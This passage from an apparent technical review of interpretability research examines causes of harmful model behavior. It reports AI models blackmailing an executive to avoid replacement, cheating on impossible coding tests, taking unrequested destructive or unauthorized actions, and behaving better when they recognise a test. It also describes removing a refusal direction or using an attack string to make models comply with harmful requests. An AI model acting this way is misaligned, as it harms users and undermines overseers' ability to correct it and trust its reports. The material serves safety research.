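Neuroscientists have found off-target effects that none of these controls would catch. The test subjects in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) included rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex, the rats performed the task badly. By the usual reasoning, this meant the motor cortex was necessary for the skill.

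According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, the senior researcher, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area permanently. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever as well as before, which suggested that it didn't need its motor cortex for the task. Earlier experiments with permanent damage had given the same result.

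The team worked out the mechanism in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which generates the timing of the song. When the team silenced Nif with muscimol, adult birds sang like young birds just starting to learn. Birds whose Nif was permanently destroyed sang normally when they resumed singing two days later.

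To see what happened in those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped at once, and some of the first songs afterward were badly degraded. Both recovered over the following hours and days. HVC's neurons probably rely on steady input from Nif to reach their firing threshold. Without it, the chain of activity that drives the song slows down or stops partway until the neurons adjust, for example by firing at a lower threshold. A computer simulation of this process predicted slower songs that ended early, and the birds sang such songs until they recovered.

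Otchy and colleagues used controls much like the ones for language models. Saline injections ruled out the injection itself as the cause of the disrupted song. Muscimol injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect on the song, so the drug leaking into HVC didn't explain the disruption either. These controls confirmed that silencing Nif disrupted the song, but they couldn't show that Nif contributed to the song's content, and apparently it didn't. Otchy and colleagues call such an area *permissive*, because the behavior needs its activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it. An *instructive* area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks.

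Removing part of a language model resembles the sudden silencing, because later layers receive an input that training did not prepare them for and may then fail at their own tasks. But the model's weights stay fixed during a test, so nothing in it corresponds to the recovery. Self-repair after an ablation happens within a single pass through the network and doesn't improve with time, so repeating the test ten days later would give the same result.

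If a company only wants to prevent deletions, it can still use a removal that works by depriving later layers of a permissive input. The removal will keep preventing deletions as long as it stays in place, whatever else it damages. But if the company trains the altered model further, the later layers may adjust to the missing input and the deletions may return.

An investigator can separate the two roles by choosing the replacement value carefully. The deadline neuron was 8 with a deadline and 4 without one, so setting it to 4 removes only the information about the deadline, while setting it to 0 also removes the constant input. If deletions stop at 0 but continue at 4, the neuron's role is probably permissive, and the urgency explanation is wrong even though the first test seemed to confirm it.

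Keeping the neuron at 0, training the model on text unrelated to deletions, and then testing it again would imitate the permanent lesion more closely, but the result would be harder to interpret. As *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out for animals, recovery may mean that the damaged area was never directly involved, or that another area has taken over its work. Otchy and colleagues could argue against a takeover because each animal's skill came back in its own peculiar form without practice. Further training can change weights throughout a model, so if the deletions came back, the investigator would have to check whether they happened in the same situations and used the same commands as before.

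## The claim that refusal runs through a single direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so when a model helps someone plan a crime, an investigator has to explain why it didn't refuse. Because refusal prevents harm, the tests are the reverse of those for a mechanism that causes harm. Removing the mechanism should make harmful answers appear, and switching it on should stop them. If refusal depends on one direction, a model may give a harmful answer simply because that direction was weak in the conversation. Researchers have tested the single-direction claim repeatedly since 2024, and the later tests support only part of it.

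### The 2024 experiments

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, then kept the direction that did best on a separate set of instructions. The chosen direction had to prevent refusals when removed and produce them when added, while changing little else.

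Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions and almost none of 100 harmless ones. Projecting the direction out sharply reduced refusals and led to harmful answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The researchers concluded that the direction was "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

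Removing the direction did little damage to general ability. Scores on tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed close to the originals in most models. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some TruthfulQA questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

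"Sufficient" means that adding the direction to an intact model produces refusals. Arditi and colleagues chose each direction for its success in both kinds of test, so the results show that such a direction exists in each model, but not that it is the only one. They call the work an existence proof and say that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In audio models, Foo and Lee found that removing directions that separate two groups of harmless requests also shifted the refusal margin, by 0.47 on average and 1.89 at most. These shifts were larger than those from random directions but much smaller than the shift of about 7 from the refusal direction.

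For Llama 2 70B, the effect of removing the direction also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message). On another set of 159 harmful requests, the altered model gave harmful answers to 62.9% without its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and to 4.4% with it. For Qwen 72B, the two figures were almost the same, at 79.2% and 78.0%.

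Arditi and colleagues also examined harmful compliance in a model they had not altered. Adding a specially constructed string of characters to a harmful request can sometimes get a model to comply. In a small Qwen model, one such string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about its level on harmless requests, while random strings left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to this activity shifted their attention from the request to the string. This fits the explanation that the model complied because the activity was low, but the observation comes from one string in one model and doesn't show that compliance depended on the drop in activity.

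### Models that reason before answering

An ordinary chat model has to refuse or comply from the first words of its answer. A reasoning model first writes out a chain of thought, so the outcome can change at many more points. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 requests to four reasoning models and generated up to five chains of thought per request and five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed much more than answers to the same request in general, so the prompt alone often didn't determine whether the model would refuse.

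In one model that had learned to reason by imitating a larger one, the first sentence of its reasoning could determine whether it complied or refused. The researchers started the model's reasoning with sentences that meant almost the same thing and generated 15 continuations from each. On a compliance scale from 0 to 1, one opening averaged 0.98 and another averaged 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome developed more gradually.

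The team then separately removed two refusal directions, one taken from the end of the prompt and the other from the reasoning text. Each removal lowered refusals in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal rate on 487 requests fell from 93.4% to 7.0% without the prompt direction and to 3.5% without the reasoning direction. But removing the reasoning direction also typically lowered scores on mathematics, science and logic tests by 5% to 30% of their original value, so some of the lost refusals may reflect more general damage. Such damage was much less of a concern in the 2024 models.

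The two directions were quite different, which suggests that more than one contributes to refusal in these models. Removing the prompt direction also left about 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs unfinished on a smaller set of requests, some of them stuck in loops. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored unfinished runs as 0, and the average compliance score was 0.56. The finished runs must therefore have averaged about 0.94, so the overall average reflects almost full compliance in those runs and zeros for the rest, rather than partial compliance on every request.

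### Many directions, one shared component

The 2024 direction is not unique, even in ordinary chat models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched activation space for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains all the directions made by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed them one at a time. In all the models they tested, they found cones with up to five dimensions that controlled refusal. So a direction can pass the removal test even though infinitely many others would too.

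These experiments concerned harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models. They compared pairs of directions by their cosine, which is 1 when the two are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to 0.

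Adding almost any of these directions nevertheless made the models refuse most requests, whether harmful or harmless. The test set contained equal numbers of both, chosen so that the unaltered model refused exactly half of each. With a direction added, the models usually refused more than 90% of each, so their accuracy stayed near 50%. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. The one for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was an AI, and the one for incomplete requests made it say briefly that it didn't understand.

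Removing the directions distinguished them better. The table shows the share of originally refused requests that the models stopped refusing after each direction was removed.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single-category direction | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective single-category direction | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Direction from a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

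This could happen if each direction is the sum of a shared part and a category-specific part, equal in length and at right angles. If the specific parts are also at right angles to each other, any two directions have a cosine of 0.5, about what the researchers measured. Projecting out one direction leaves half of the shared part. The specific parts mostly average out over 11 categories, so projecting out the average direction leaves only a twelfth of the shared part. But adding any single direction always adds some of the shared part, and enough of it produces refusals. A researcher who ran only the sufficiency test would have concluded that the 11 directions were interchangeable.

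Joad and colleagues also report that removing the main safety direction made refusals collapse in the safety categories but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in others. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where removing that direction stopped only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals on the pooled requests. Their analysis with sparse autoencoders supports a shared component more directly. It found a small core of features that were active across many kinds of refusal, and a longer list that appeared in only one or a few.

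### What the direction acts on, and what acts on it

A direction has to change later computation to produce a refusal. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced these changes in three models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering, then estimated which connections carried the difference. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect. That was 900 connections in the smallest model and more than 13,000 in the other two.

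They repeated the experiment in two of the models with steering vectors found by three different methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through nearly the same connections. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while random circuits twice as large reproduced less than a tenth of the effect.

Cheng and colleagues then tested separately the effects of where the attention heads attend and what they write. When they held the attention pattern at its unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. When they instead held the content that the heads read and pass on at its unsteered values, steering lost 64%. Steering toward or away from refusal therefore works mainly by changing what the heads write, and only slightly by changing where they attend.

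The attack string in the 2024 study seemed to work in the opposite way, by drawing attention away from the request. The two findings are compatible because attention to the request helps produce the refusal direction, and steering skips that step by adding or subtracting the direction itself. Explaining how steering works therefore doesn't explain how the model comes to refuse, which an investigator of a real harmful answer needs to know.

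*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined this earlier part. The experiment copied only the component of the activations that carried moral content between matched requests, then measured how much of the effect of copying the full activations remained. In OLMo-3 7B, this component reproduced 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgments but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Refusal seemed to depend on a narrower signal of harm that lay mostly outside the moral content. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 79% and 85%, so refusal there seemed to draw on moral content broadly. The OLMo comparison used only 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal included zero.

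Removal had different side effects in the two models, which fits this account. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero but lowered accuracy on moral judgments only from 75% to 73%. In Llama, removal lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions left it at about 75%. Many parts of OLMo also contribute to the refusal signal. The top attention head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%.

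### Features that become active after a removal

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to look for redundancy. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a set of features whose removal made the model comply, and they found one for about 70% of the prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 33% in Gemma 2 2B. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

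Many of the features in these sets were not active on the prompts tested. Setting an inactive feature to zero should change nothing, so the researchers removed only the active ones. Harmful answers fell from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. The inactive features had apparently become active once the others were removed, and kept the model refusing. This looks like the dormant backup that Ahmad and colleagues could not rule out in their gradual ablation work.

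The evidence for a backup is weaker in Llama than it first appears. After the removal, 74% of the inactive features in Llama became active, but almost all of those did so on the marker that opens every text. A token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a feature's activation on this marker is the same for every request, harmful or not. These features may be responding to the unnatural activations that the removal creates, or supplying a constant input that later layers need. In Gemma, the features became active on a wider range of tokens. Forcing them on also made Gemma warn that meditation was harmful and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it, so they can promote refusal, at least at the values tested.

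### Counting refusals

The number of refusals that a removal stops also depends on how researchers define refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested Gemma 2 9B on harmful requests and on requests to reveal its instructions. For each kind of request, they removed the 250 features most associated with it and measured refusal in two ways. A program searched for typical refusal phrases, and a language model sorted the answers into formal refusals ("I cannot..."), less direct deflections, and other answers.

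| Requests | Refusals by phrase search | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, model unaltered | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, features removed | 55% | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Own instructions, model unaltered | 100% | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Own instructions, features removed | 35% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

For requests about the model's instructions, removal appears to have stopped 65% of refusals when measured by phrase search. But most of the lost formal refusals became deflections, and the model still avoided 90% of the requests. By the earlier bounds, the probability of necessity is at least 0.65 for refusing in recognizable words, but the lower bound is only 0.10 for avoiding the request at all. For harmful requests, few refusals became deflections, though the phrase search still gave a larger drop than the language model did (45 points against 30). There were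 only 20 requests of each kind, so the 10% in the last row is two answers.

Khindkar and Povarova also changed the wording of refusals by adding the direction for harmful requests while the model was declining to reveal its instructions. It still refused, but words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave at most 2.16. The word list includes some stock refusal phrases, so part of the rise is a shift to more formulaic refusals. Still, an intervention can clearly change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses.

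Phrase searches can also count broken text as compliance, because gibberish contains no apology. Arditi and colleagues addressed this by having a separate model judge whether each answer was harmful. Prakash and colleagues found that the same judge could rate garbled answers as safe, so they used a different one. Researchers measuring harmful compliance should count coherent answers that help with the harmful request. By that standard, removing the direction can have much less effect than internal measures suggest, as it did in some of the audio models.

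### A control handle is not the whole mechanism

The experiments strongly support the claim that a single direction can control refusal in many chat models, which makes it a control handle in Joshi and colleagues' terms. The evidence is against the much stronger claim that refusal has a single mechanism. Other directions also control refusal, different kinds of refusal have partly different directions, and many components produce the signal. Knowing only that one direction can turn refusal off therefore doesn't explain why a model fails to refuse a particular request.

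*Minionese* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some attacks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. When a model complies with a harmful request, weak activation along the refusal direction could therefore mean that the model never represented the request as harmful, or that it did but this didn't lead to a refusal. A developer would fix these two failures in different ways.

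Restoring the refusal direction can't show whether a model failed to register that a request was harmful or registered the harm but still complied. It would probably bring the refusal back in both cases, since adding the direction makes models refuse even a question about yoga. To distinguish the two, the investigator has to intervene earlier, by raising the harmfulness signal to its normal level for similar requests and leaving the refusal direction alone. If the model then refuses, the original failure was probably in registering the harm. If the signal was already at that level when the model complied, the failure came after the model registered the harm.

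## Tests on misaligned behavior: personas, emotions and awareness of being tested

Besides complying with harmful requests, models can do harm that nobody asked for, such as answering an ordinary question with malicious advice or blackmailing an employee to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this *misaligned* behavior, and since 2025 they have found several features and directions that raise its rate, lower it, or do both. How much we can infer about the cause from these results depends on whether someone trained the model to misbehave and on how the researchers suppressed the mechanism.

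### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One version, trained on bad car advice, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

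To look for a cause, this OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original model and nine badly trained versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. They picked 1,000 features whose activation had risen after the bad training and steered the original model with each one. Ten stood out for producing misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

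The strongest feature, which the team named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions suppressed their misalignment. The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with everything else they tend to do. There is also some evidence for this that doesn't depend on steering. When the team rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers, references to a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its chain of thought.

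The same results are also evidence against a single mechanism. All ten features could both induce and suppress misalignment, but they produced different kinds of misalignment. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Each bad dataset gave the model a different mix of misbehavior, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes.

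A rise in the toxic persona feature's activation isn't always enough to cause misaligned behavior. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already much more active, but the model's misalignment score was still zero. This makes the feature useful as an early warning. Either the rise was too small to cause misbehavior, or the misbehavior needed something else as well.

### Persona features in four smaller models

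Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models and reported the rates in both directions. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and trained a twin on good advice about the same subject. They asked each version eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had a language model judge the 240 answers. The harmfully trained versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the twins at most 0.42%.

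The team looked at the features that differed most between the twins and chose about 30 per model whose labels suggested a connection with misalignment. They then added these features to the well-behaved versions, and 25 of the 126 induced misalignment. The table compares the highest misalignment rate that any single feature produced in each model with the highest rate that harmful training produced.

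| Model | Highest rate from harmful training | Highest rate from adding one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

As a stricter control than random directions, they also steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same list of features that harmful training had strengthened most. Even at their most effective steering strengths, these features produced misaligned answers only 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. So most of what harmful training changes does not have this effect. How much training had changed a feature also didn't predict how well it steered.

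Subtracting features from the misaligned models gave mixed results. In Gemma 2, a feature for megalomaniacal declarations passed both tests. Adding it to the well-behaved versions produced misaligned answers more than 30% of the time, and subtracting it lowered the misaligned versions' rates to about 1% for all three kinds of training. But subtracting the feature that induced misalignment most strongly in Gemma 2, which concerns prescriptive views about gender, did not suppress misalignment across all three kinds of training. Neither did subtracting the strongest one in Qwen. The misaligned models apparently didn't depend on these two features, even though adding them can produce misalignment.

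Some evidence points toward a more unified cause. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that the directions for misalignment converge across models trained on different subjects. The two findings are compatible, since several features can share a component. The 11 directions for different kinds of refusal likewise shared a component without being interchangeable.

### Subtracting is more than removing

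Both teams suppressed a feature by subtracting a fixed multiple of its direction at every token, choosing the multiple that worked best without making the text incoherent. This differs from an ablation because it can push the model far past its original position. Suppose harmful training raises the average position along a persona direction from 1 to 3. Subtracting 2 would undo the change, but subtracting 10 would move the average to −7, a value the model never reaches on its own, and may suppress misalignment by strengthening whatever the opposite direction represents.

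Data from Vetter and colleagues show that an intervention can work well without removing anything. When they added a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty to Gemma 2 trained on harmful medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.5% to 1.25% (from 66 to 3 out of 240). By the bounds given earlier, the probability of necessity for this intervention is at least 0.95, yet few people would conclude that a lack of politeness had made the model malicious. Harmful training had weakened this feature, though, so adding it back does reverse part of what the training did. In Llama, strengthening a feature for describing itself as an assistant lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

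A cleaner necessity test would set the persona feature in the misaligned model to its value in the well-behaved twin on the same prompt. If misalignment fell as far as it did under steering, the increase in that feature would have been necessary for the misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues also tried to make the features more active through training instead of steering. They collected the web documents that activated each feature most, many of them about villains, domination or manipulation, and fine-tuned the models on them. The matching feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. This didn't produce coherent misalignment, but the models often wrote like web pages afterward, which left them poorly able to give misaligned advice. Models trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from such documents did become misaligned, in up to 10.8% of their answers. Increased feature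 activity therefore doesn't fully explain the misalignment, and the form of the training text matters too.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed people in 22% of runs in a set of test scenarios, although nobody had trained it to do so. In a typical scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant. It reads that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

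Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) traces part of this behavior to directions that represent emotions. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through it, and extracted a characteristic direction, or emotion vector, for each emotion. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user says they took Tylenol and asks for advice, raising the stated dose to a dangerous level makes the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active, although only a number in the prompt has changed.

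In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became active while the model read other people's desperate emails. It rose again while the model worked out its own response, peaked as the model decided on blackmail, and returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. To test whether the vector drove the decision, the researchers used it to steer the model. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* reports blackmail rates of 72% when steering toward desperation and zero when steering away from it or toward calm.

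The effect is large in both directions, and the behavior arose without deliberate training, which makes this one of the best cases for a named mechanism. But emotions other than desperation also affected blackmail. Weakening the "nervous" vector increased it, as did moderate anger. Strong anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage. Someone who measured only blackmail would see the rate fall under strong anger and might mistake that for an improvement.

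Anthropic found a similar pattern in coding tasks with impossible requirements, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating. Adding the desperation vector increased cheating, and adding the calm vector reduced it. Weakening calm increased cheating as much as adding desperation did, and came with outbursts in capital letters. With added desperation, the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. The text should have changed in the same way if the two vectors were opposite ends of one scale, so they seem to affect cheating through partly different mechanisms.

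Calm can make some kinds of harm more likely. Anthropic also investigated reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of that part of the model's system card (the report a company publishes with a new model), steering with vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering with vectors for frustration and paranoia made them rarer. The suggested reason is that the positive vectors cut short the deliberation in which the model would have noticed the risk. In unsteered transcripts, positive emotions were also high and negative ones low just before destructive commands, so the effect is probably not just a product of steering.

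An investigator who generalized from the blackmail study might steer the database agent toward calm to prevent deletions, and cause more of them. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, an emotion vector that controls one harmful behavior may not control others, and may even affect them in the opposite direction.

### Directions that predict misbehavior without controlling it

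Two independent projects compared directions in a model's activations that predict misbehavior with directions that change it. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* studied Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed an executive in about two-thirds of runs on a single prompt. Because every run used the same prompt, the author could compare the model's activations in runs that ended in blackmail with those in runs that didn't. One direction distinguished the two groups, but steering along it had no useful effect. Steering along a nearby direction, which contrasts desperation with calm, raised and lowered the blackmail rate.

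*Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat* had a similar result for models trained to cheat. A probe predicted cheating, but suppressing the probe's direction didn't reduce it. Steering along emotion directions did change the cheating rate, as did steering along a direction built from contrasting stories about AI agents with and without authorization for their actions. Steering one way along this authorization direction raised cheating by up to 52 percentage points over the full range of strengths, and steering the other way lowered it by up to 45 points from its normal rate. The author had first removed the direction's overlap with the calm vector, so that overlap can't explain the effect.

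A direction that reveals a model's decision may only reflect an outcome already determined elsewhere in the model. The directions that worked in these projects represent the model's situation, such as how desperate it is or whether it has permission, and are more likely to come before the decision. An investigator who starts with the activations that best separate harmful runs from harmless ones may therefore start too late in the computation.

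Authorization may matter in models that nobody trained to cheat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes transcripts in which an early version took a consequential action that the user hadn't asked for, while its activations represented the user as having approved it. The evidence comes from a tool that translates activations into sentences, so showing that this representation caused the action would still require a steering experiment.

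### Suppressing awareness of being tested

All of these experiments used artificial scenarios, and models often recognize them as tests, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This awareness can appear in a model's written reasoning or only in its activations. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, its harm rate in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

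Anthropic tested the role of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become more aware of evaluations over the later stages of its training. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, steering against features and directions related to evaluation made the model mention being tested less often and sometimes led to more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the rate of misaligned responses rose from 0% to 8%. On those figures, if the steering affected nothing else, evaluation awareness was necessary for good behavior in 8% of the runs.

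The experiments on Claude Mythos Preview had better controls. Anthropic built three vectors by subtracting activations on matched prompts. One contrasted agents that recognize a test with agents that don't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the last contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. The researchers set the steering strength to a tenth of the average size of the middle layer's activations, about the most they could use without getting strange outputs.

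Suppressing the awareness vectors made the model mention evaluation less often and misbehave somewhat more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose only slightly, with no transcript rated above 4 out of 10 for it even after steering, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Overall, the steered model still misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without steering. (The experiments used an early version of Mythos Preview.)

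The drop in talk of evaluation helps confirm that the vectors had their intended effect, but they may also have reduced the model's suspicion that something is wrong. A prompt in which an agent notices a test probably involves that suspicion too. Reducing it could make a model more willing to help with misuse, whether or not it thinks the request is a test. The largest effect was on help with misuse, and a vector about trains doesn't control for suspicion.

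A better control would apply the same vectors to requests from real users. Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions and found signs of evaluation awareness in only 0.3%, compared with 7.6% of turns in its artificial audits. With so little awareness to suppress, a vector that affects only awareness should hardly change behavior in real use. If cooperation with misuse rose there too, the vector would have to be acting through something else.

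Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve behavior, either. In some of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts, the model's activations suggested that it thought it was being tested, and it behaved well. In others, it apparently thought the environment was fake, and then took an unauthorized action or complied with a request it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic did not suppress awareness in these cases. If the model misbehaved because nothing seemed to be at stake, suppressing awareness would have made it behave better.

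### How awareness distorts tests of other mechanisms

Evaluation awareness can hide the effect of a different mechanism. Suppose an investigator tests the database agent in a simulated company and removes the urgency feature, both with evaluation awareness intact and with it suppressed. The agent deletes records in this many of 100 runs:

| | Urgency intact | Urgency removed |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness intact | 10 | 8 |
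| Awareness suppressed | 40 | 10 |

In an ordinary evaluation, the investigator would see only the first row. The drop from 10 to 8 could easily be chance, so urgency would look unimportant. In the second row, where the agent no longer treats the situation as a test, urgency accounts for most of the deletions. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is 0.20 in the first row and 0.75 in the second.

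An intervention can also change harmful behavior by changing the model's awareness of being tested. If steering toward desperation makes the model less likely to treat a scenario as a test, blackmail might rise for that reason, and desperation would be only an indirect cause. Researchers can check for this by measuring evaluation awareness in the steered runs, or by holding activations along the awareness direction at their unsteered values while they add desperation.

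This possibility is serious for the blackmail results. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results on blackmail and similar scenarios. Haiku's responses, like Sonnet 4.5's before them, had often stated that the model was being tested, so the company no longer trusted the scenarios to represent real situations. The emotion experiments used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed in 22% of runs, whereas the released version rarely does. Either later training reduced the disposition to blackmail, or the released version more often recognizes the scenario as a test.

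Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Awareness that a model doesn't mention is harder to measure. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used both a probe and a tool that describes activations in words, and their results agreed only weakly. An investigator can avoid much of this problem by continuing transcripts from real use, where awareness of being tested seems rare, although Anthropic warns that it may be more common in high-stakes situations.

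### Late layers and gating neurons

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, searched whole models for the parts involved in harmful text, rather than looking for a concept chosen in advance, such as a persona or an emotion. They used *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given part. They tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came in pairs, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one for a tutorial on making a book.

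For each pair, they patched one part's activations from the harmless prompt into the harmful one and recorded the probabilities for the next token. If |P − Q| is the sum over all tokens of the differences between two sets of probabilities, the part's indirect effect is

IE = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

If the outputs for the two prompts start 1.2 apart and the patch reduces the distance to 0.9, the indirect effect is 0.3. A negative value means the patch moved the output further from the harmless prompt's output.

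The effects were largest in the late layers and came mostly from MLPs, reaching about 0.15 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. Most attention layers had effects near zero, and patching the last layer had a negative effect. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLPs produce a signal about harm, and that a sparse set of neurons in the last layer acts as a gate that allows or blocks the harmful text.

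The experiment doesn't establish this, because it didn't measure harm. A bomb request and a book request lead to different next tokens for many reasons, including the topic and whether the model begins to refuse. In the most closely examined pair, patching a late layer changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word begins a refusal or a set of instructions.

The results for whole layers are also hard to reconcile with the procedure described. If a patch replaces every activation in the residual stream at some layer, the later layers receive only the harmless prompt's values and should produce exactly that prompt's output. Every layer should therefore get the highest possible score. Scores near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last suggest that the patch did something else, perhaps because the tokens of the two prompts didn't line up.

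The evidence for gating neurons is weakest. Patching small blocks of neurons had effects of around one ten-thousandth, and none was statistically significant. Ganguli and Moraffah interpret this as a sign that few neurons matter, but one would expect the same result if the effect were spread over many neurons. To support their claim, they would need to find a small group of neurons that changes harmful answers when removed together. Steering the three late layers with the largest effects improved the model's defense against harmful prompts by only about 4%.

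### Planted and natural causes

In several of these cases, researchers had trained the models to misbehave, which makes a cause much easier to find and confirm. They can subtract the model's activations before the training from those after it, which is how the OpenAI team narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000. They also know that whatever the training changed is enough to cause the misbehavior, so a cause must be somewhere in the difference between the two versions.

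Wang and colleagues list further reasons why theirs was an easy case. They knew which misbehavior to look for and already had a set of prompts that brought it out. It appeared often, and a grader could recognize it. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so they could expect a shift toward misaligned characters to be among the most noticeable changes. An investigator of a real incident may have only one transcript, a rare behavior, and a model whose training lasted months and changed many things at once.

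The table compares the main cases. Unless noted otherwise, necessity means steering against the mechanism reduced the harm, which is weaker evidence than an ablation. A dash means no single before-and-after rate applies.

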